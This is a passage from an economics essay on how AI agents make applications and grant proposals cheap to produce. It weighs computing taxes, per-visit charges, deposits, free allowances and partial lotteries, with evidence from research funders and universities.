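A narrower measure would tax only the computing that agents use. In Tullock's raffle, rivals spend the same total whatever a unit of effort costs. If a tax doubled the price of computing, the four rivals would still spend $75, but $37.50 of it would go to the government and they would buy half as much computing. The tax would halve the waste without saving the rivals any money. Some of the waste would return if they could switch to untaxed effort, such as writing by hand.

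The larger problem with taxing computing is that people also use it for useful work. Suppose an agent uses one cent of computing to write and send an application. Adding $6 to that cost would take a tax of 60,000 percent, which would also add $6 to every cent of computing people use to understand a medical bill or check a contract. A tax of 100 percent would add little to the cost of those uses, but it would add only one cent to the cost of an application, which would discourage almost nobody.

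The government could try to tax only the computing that people use in contests, but somebody would have to read users' conversations to classify them. Many tasks, such as researching a firm before applying to it, would count as both contest and non-contest uses. People could also avoid the tax by running a model on their own computers. A fee on each application is better targeted, because employers' reading time depends on the number and length of applications, regardless of the computing used to produce them.

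Companies that sell agents may collect something like this tax for themselves. Shahidi and colleagues think an agent's price could rise with the stakes if more computing makes the agent perform better. A seller with little competition could then add a large margin and would have no obligation to spend the money on helping the losers.

### Charging agents when they arrive

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for other companies' websites, has already introduced "pay-per-crawl", which lets a site's owner charge AI agents for collecting its pages. The reasoning is that agents' visits cost website owners money, so the agents' users should pay. Shahidi and colleagues call this reasoning Pigouvian, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued for taxing people on the harm they do to others. They expect similar charges elsewhere, such as a price for each social media post.

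A per-visit charge would cost the most for agents that race to be first. An agent that checks a job board every minute makes 43,200 visits in a 30-day month, which would cost $43.20 at a tenth of a cent each. Checking once a day would cost 3 cents.

But the website sets the price to cover its own costs or make a profit, and has no reason to include what rivals lose. For the $5 application, it would charge the $2 and ignore the $4 that rivals lose. The charge could discourage useful searching. If 200 shops each charged 5 cents, an agent would pay $10 to compare them, probably more than it would save on a kettle, so its user might go back to the two or three shops she already knows. Shops that want customers have little reason to charge, but a platform that earns money from people looking at advertisements might set the price high enough to keep agents out. Any such charge also depends on recognising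 agents, since one that passes for a person pays nothing.

### People who can't afford to pay

A corrective fee relies on what people will pay as a measure of how much they value something. Forty applications at $6 each cost $240, which a well-paid lawyer would hardly notice but an unemployed cleaner might not have, even though the job may matter far more to the cleaner. An employer who treats payment as a sign of interest would partly be selecting for wealth.

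One remedy is a free allowance of the coins workers spend to apply. The platform that Filippas, Fradkin and Horton studied randomly gave 753,609 new workers 20, 40, 60 or 80 free coins. Workers with 80 sent about 48 percent more applications than those with the usual 20, and were nearly 30 percent more likely to be hired. Many workers stopped applying exactly when their free coins ran out, which suggests that even a small fee puts some people off. But many others stopped long before theirs ran out, so money wasn't the main obstacle for them.

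Workers with more coins applied less selectively, to older advertisements and in more categories of work, and a smaller share of their applications succeeded. The extra applications raised earnings by 45 to 79 cents each, but each took $1.90 worth of the worker's time. An agent that cut that time to almost nothing would make the extra applications worthwhile for workers, though this calculation leaves out what employers spend on reading applications. Filippas and colleagues found little sign that the newcomers were taking jobs from other people, but their test could easily miss jobs taken from established workers.

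A refundable deposit would cost serious applicants less than a fee. Suppose each applicant pays $6 and gets it back unless the employer marks the application as clearly unsuitable. An applicant who is suitable for nine in ten of the jobs they apply for loses 60 cents per application on average, while someone whose agent applies everywhere and who is unsuitable for eight in ten loses $4.80. Employers couldn't be allowed to keep forfeited deposits, because they would then profit from marking everyone as unsuitable. A person with 40 applications open would also have $240 tied up until the employers replied. Because a suitable applicant gets the $6 back, a deposit doesn't charge her for the $4 she takes from her rivals.

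Free allowances have a similar gap, because an application within the allowance costs its sender nothing. The platform could fix this by letting people exchange unused coins for cash. Somebody with 20 free coins could then lose up to $3 by applying carelessly, without spending her own money. The platform in these experiments doesn't let people do this, and its coins expire after a year. If it allowed exchanges, people with no interest in the work would sign up for the $3, and their agents could open many accounts, so the platform would have to check that each person had only one.

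## Lotteries and minimum thresholds

A draw is free to enter, and applicants can't improve their chances in it by writing a better letter. If chance decides part of a contest, they gain less from extra effort.

In Tullock's raffle, four equal rivals for a $100 prize spend $75 between them. Suppose the organiser tosses a coin once everyone has applied. If it lands heads, the raffle goes ahead as before, and if it lands tails, the organiser draws one of the four names at random. Effort now affects the result only half the time, so each rival treats the prize as if it were $50 and spends $9.38 instead of $18.75. Together they spend $37.50. Halving the prize would reduce spending by the same amount, but the winner would receive only $50. The total in Tullock's formula doesn't depend on how much effort costs, so the coin toss halves spending whether people write by hand or use agents.

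The draw makes the organiser less likely to select the best candidate. If the contest picks the best candidate 60 percent of the time and the draw 25 percent of the time, the mixture does so 42.5 percent of the time, a loss of 17.5 percentage points. If the best candidate is worth $100 more than whoever wins instead, the loss averages $17.50, which is less than the $37.50 gain, so the draw is worthwhile. If the gap is $300, the loss averages $52.50 and the draw isn't worthwhile.

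The candidates keep the savings, though, while the organiser bears the loss, so an employer has little reason to draw lots unless it also saves reading time. A public research funder has more reason to, because the hours that researchers spend on proposals would otherwise go into research.

### Drawing lots among near-equals

A lottery sacrifices less quality when it is limited to similarly good candidates. If 1,000 people apply for one fellowship and their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best applicant averages 99.9 and the top ten average 99.45. Picking one of those ten at random gives up less than half a point on average. These ten also have the strongest reason to spend heavily on overtaking one another.

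Li and Qiu's *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) works out the best rule for an organiser who cares about both choosing well and what candidates spend. Suppose there are two candidates, and each can look better than they are at a cost of 1 percent of the prize's value per point of quality. In one of the paper's examples, a candidate of quality 30 who passed for 40 would raise their chance of winning from 9 to 16 percent. That gain of 7 percentage points is worth less than the 10 percent of the prize it costs, so the candidate is honest. A candidate of quality 70 who passed for 80 would gain 15 percentage points, from 49 to 64 percent, at the same cost, so that candidate exaggerates.

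The organiser can prevent exaggeration in the middle of the quality range by letting the chance of winning rise by only one percentage point for each point of quality. One such rule starts at quality 40, with a 16 percent chance, and stops at about 69, with a 45 percent chance. Better candidates in that band are still likelier to win, but they gain nothing overall by exaggerating. Above the band, the better candidate always wins, and candidates still exaggerate but put slightly less into it.

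Li and Qiu prove that, in any part of the range, the organiser does best either to remove the reason to exaggerate completely or to let people compete in full. With one prize and a great many candidates, the random band becomes very narrow and sits near the top, but an organiser who leaves it out still loses a share of the achievable benefit that doesn't fade as the number of candidates grows. When there are many prizes, such as university places, the band belongs around the cutoff. Li and Qiu cite research on Turkish admissions which found that allocating some places at random, especially among low scorers, reduced stress for students overall.

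This remedy becomes more drastic as exaggeration gets cheaper. If agents cut the cost of looking one point better to 0.1% of the prize's value, a lottery that stopped all exaggeration could raise the chance of winning by only 0.1 percentage points for each point of quality. It would have to ignore quality almost entirely.

### A draw that increases effort

Organisers who want more effort may also choose a draw, as Valvassori Bolgè shows. Suppose a contest has one $100 prize for every four people, and effort costs its square in dollars, so 5 units cost $25 and 10 units cost $100. If the best performers win, one person in four does 10 units and the others stay out. If everyone who does at least 5 units enters a draw, all four do 5 units, because a one-in-four chance of $100 is worth $25. Total effort per four people doubles from 10 units to 20, and in both cases it costs them $100, the full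 value of the prize.

Adding a lottery to a minimum standard therefore saves nothing if the standard is the highest that people are willing to meet. If the organiser required 1 unit instead, the four people would spend $4 in total.

Valvassori Bolgè finds that when an organiser wants people to put in effort, a lottery helps if judges can measure performance accurately, because competition would otherwise be so intense that many people would drop out. If judges make large errors, luck already makes the competition less intense, and the organiser should take the top performers. Funders usually give the opposite reason for drawing lots, which is that reviewers can't tell proposals apart. Valvassori Bolgè's model doesn't cover AI that lets people compete with almost no effort.

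### When some people are better at faking

In Li and Qiu's model, exaggerating is equally hard for everyone. But people with better agents will find it easier, and Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, study what an employer should do about that. The employer in their model can check an applicant's record, such as qualifications and work history, but has to judge everything else from letters and take-home tasks.

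Suppose Ana and Ben have the same record, but an honest account of their other qualities would earn Ana 60 points and Ben 40. If the employer asks for 80 points, Ana has to exaggerate by 20 and Ben by 40. Because Ben has to exaggerate more, the employer can set a requirement that only Ana thinks is worth meeting. If agents make exaggerating easier for both to the same degree, the employer can raise the requirement. But if Ben becomes five times as good at exaggerating as Ana, adding 40 points takes him only as much effort as adding 8 would take her, and he gets the job.

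Qian and Yu prove that as such differences grow, the benefit of using these materials shrinks to zero, even if the employer uses them optimally, so the best rule approaches hiring on records alone. The proof assumes that among people with the same record, skill at exaggerating does not predict ability to do the job. This is plausible for surgeons who use AI to polish their CVs, but less so for copywriters.

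When the differences are large but not enormous, a second route gives the employer most of the value the materials can still provide. The employer hires the people with the strongest records without asking them for anything else. Some of those who fall short may then try to meet a demanding standard, which is worthwhile only for people who are both very good at the job and good at presenting themselves. Few jobs are filled this way, but the people who get them can be better than those they replace. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, each is worth at least 5 after subtracting the effort of meeting the standard, compared with about 4.5 for the people displaced. The employer can also offer an easier standard that gives those who meet it, say, a 40 percent chance of the job.

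An employer who cares only about the quality of its hires may never stop requiring letters, because it loses nothing by asking for them even when they no longer affect whom it hires. Qian and Yu show that the effort of writing them can offset nearly all of the job's value to applicants. Hiring based on records also shuts out newcomers, unless they can use the second route.

### Funders that draw lots

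The Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots among some proposals since 2022. According to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), reviewers could easily spot the best and worst proposals but gave most of the others some kind of B. The foundation now uses a statistical model that gives each proposal a range of possible ranks. If the range straddles the funding line, the panel can put the proposal into a draw with others like it or fund none of them. The article also mentions an experiment in which 43 reviewers scored the same 25 NIH applications and hardly agreed.

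Another Chinese report, *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026), describes a register of a dozen or so funders that have tried lotteries, with 11 new cases since 2022. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has put every proposal that passes its quality check into a draw for exploratory grants of NZ$150,000. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany added a draw to Experiment!, a scheme of small grants for risky ideas. According to DORA (2025), an initiative to reform research assessment, a pure lottery avoids bias and saves work but ignores quality and gives losers no feedback, so the foundation combined it with peer review.

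The largest body of results comes from the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences. Since 2022 its Fellows have checked whether each application for a small research grant is good enough, and a draw has chosen among the roughly 60 percent that pass. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports over 1,100 applications in the latest round, up from about 600 before the trial. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13 to 19 percent of applicants and from 11 to 17 percent of winners. Their share of awards was two points below their share of applications both before and after, so most of the gain came from their larger share of applications. The draw itself seems to have helped non-white applicants as a whole. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular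 with minority, junior scholars* gives interim figures showing that they rose from 25 to 35 percent of applicants and from 19 to 34 percent of winners.

ChatGPT came out in the year the trial began, so AI could have caused some of the increase in applications. To isolate the lottery's effect, *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compares the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships, which AI should also have affected, and attributes about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery. Emond, who runs research funding at the Academy, told *Nature* that many academics used to rule themselves out because they assumed colleagues at leading universities would take every grant.

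Having more applicants helps diversity but also increases wasted effort. If the number of grants stays the same, 1,100 applicants will spend less total time than 600 did only if each application takes at least 45 percent less time. The Academy wanted to save applicants time, but its published results don't show whether it succeeded.

### Drawing lots before anyone writes a proposal

In 2024, the Freiraum programme of a German foundation for university teaching held a lottery before peer review. It invited entries of up to 1,500 characters, drew 500 of the 5,792 eligible ones, and asked only those applicants for full proposals. Reviewers then chose 152 projects. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the process cost €4.2 million, or 8 percent of the money available, and would have cost €13.1 million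 if every willing applicant had written a full proposal. The second figure relies on applicants saying whether they would have written one, and more people may well say yes than would actually do it.

A full proposal took about 72 hours of work, including collaborators' time, and a short entry took nearly 11. The 6,033 short entries took roughly 65,000 hours in total, about twice as many as the 461 full proposals. An agent could write a 1,500-character entry in seconds, so agents could save the most time on short entries, as long as the number of entries didn't rise sharply.

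Women's share of applicants rose from 41 percent in 2022 to 45 percent under the lottery, and their share of winners rose from 38 to about 47 percent. But in 2022 the programme took applications first come, first served, so the change may be due to removing the advantage of applying quickly rather than to the lottery itself. The increase among winners is also barely distinguishable from chance.

| Where the draw comes | Example | Who writes a full proposal | Who still gains from polishing it |
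|---|---|---|---|
| Among near-ties at the funding line | Swiss National Science Foundation | Everyone | Anyone near the edges of the tied group |
| Among all proposals above a quality bar | British Academy | Everyone | Anyone near the bar |
| Before review | Freiraum | People who win the draw | People who win the draw |

Employers could use the last design for supervised tests that take too long to give to everyone. If 200 people have the right qualifications, a firm could draw 20 at random and test each for two hours. If applicants' value to the firm is spread evenly from $0 to $100, the best of 20 is worth $95.24 on average and the best of 200 is worth $99.50. The firm would lose about $4 of value on average and save 360 hours of testing, and applicants would have no reason to write letters.

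### University places by lot

Valvassori Bolgè mentions two recent cases. The University of Amsterdam chose an unweighted lottery for admission to its medical degree in 2026/27. Its vice-dean of education defended the lottery as giving all candidates an equal chance. The University of Jena in Germany draws lots only for places left over after the normal selection.

Amsterdam's lottery should remove nearly all the reward for essays, coaching and anything else beyond the entry requirements. It also removes the reward for learning more chemistry than required, though some of that extra chemistry is useful to a doctor. The lottery is too recent to show how its students will do.

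### One entry per person

A draw without a limit on entries works like Tullock's raffle, because people can improve their chances by entering more often. If 100 people enter once each, everyone has a 1 percent chance. If one person's agent enters 100 times under different names, their chance rises to about 50 percent and everyone else's falls to about half a percent. If all 100 people do the same, each is back to a 1 percent chance and the organiser has 10,000 entries. A lottery therefore needs the same identity checks as a cap.

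Even if each person gets only one entry, lower entry costs can attract enough people to cancel the savings. If meeting the threshold costs $25, four people will enter a lottery for a $100 prize. If agents cut that cost to 25 cents, it is worth entering until there are 400 people, who together still spend $100. Total spending falls only if fewer than 400 people are eligible. With 50 eligible people, it would be $12.50.

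### The contest moves to the bar

A minimum threshold screens out hopeless entries, but it also gives people something to compete over. Suppose a grant is worth $50,000 to a researcher, and a lottery funds one in five of the proposals that pass the threshold. Passing is then worth $10,000, so a researcher just below the threshold has a reason to spend nearly that much on improvements. Under a strict ranking, the same improvements could be worth $50,000, so the lottery reduces the incentive to compete but doesn't remove it.

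An applicant's chance can jump sharply even when the difference in quality is tiny. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight proposals and two grants. One proposal wins outright and two share a draw for the other grant. If one reviewer gives the fourth-best proposal one more point, it joins the draw, and its chance rises from zero to a third. In real scores from the Swiss foundation and two AI conferences, one point from one reviewer could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

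Goldberg and colleagues propose odds that rise steadily with the score. If four proposals score 30, 40, 70 and 80 out of 100 and there are two grants, their chances could be 0, 20, 80 and 100 percent. An extra point then adds at most two percentage points to a proposal's chances. But far more applicants gain from an extra point than under a cutoff, and if polishing takes almost no time or money, even that small gain may be enough reason to do it.

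AI can also make the bar useless by helping nearly everyone clear it, as may be happening with the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. A draw among the roughly 16,000 proposals that pass would be close to a pure lottery. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* recommends lotteries anyway because, it argues, AI has made how well a proposal reads a poor guide to how good the science is. If that is right, raising the bar would mostly make applicants compete on writing again. Agents would be less help in clearing a bar based on interviews or past work, which is also why Qian and Yu's employer falls back on records.

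### Fairness and merit

When reviewers can't tell two proposals apart, a draw treats the two researchers equally, whereas deciding by a half-point difference in score favours whoever got the kinder reviewer. *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026), an opinion piece in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, argues that luck has always played a part above a certain level of quality, and that funders who run an open lottery acknowledge this and save time. A draw also gives an applicant with a $200 agent the same chance as one with a free agent, at least once both have passed the minimum threshold.

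Opponents of lotteries say that prizes should go to people who have earned them, and that taxpayers won't like research money depending on luck. 虎嗅网 also reports an objection from philosophers of science that a project's value depends partly on how it builds on existing methods and problems, which experts can judge but which has no effect on a draw.

Both objections are strongest against pure lotteries, since a minimum threshold keeps experts involved. The merit objection is also stronger for some kinds of effort than others. A student who has spent years mastering chemistry has a real complaint if a draw treats her like someone who barely met the requirements, but an applicant whose agent produced the most polished of 16,000 proposals has a much weaker one.

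According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), surveys have found that most scientists with PhDs support some randomness in awarding grants. Only half of Freiraum's applicants preferred its lottery-first system overall, though 84 percent preferred its workload. Just 35 percent thought it fairer than ordinary review, and 25 percent thought it would fund better projects. At least one in seven therefore preferred the lottery overall without thinking it fairer, probably because it took less of their time.
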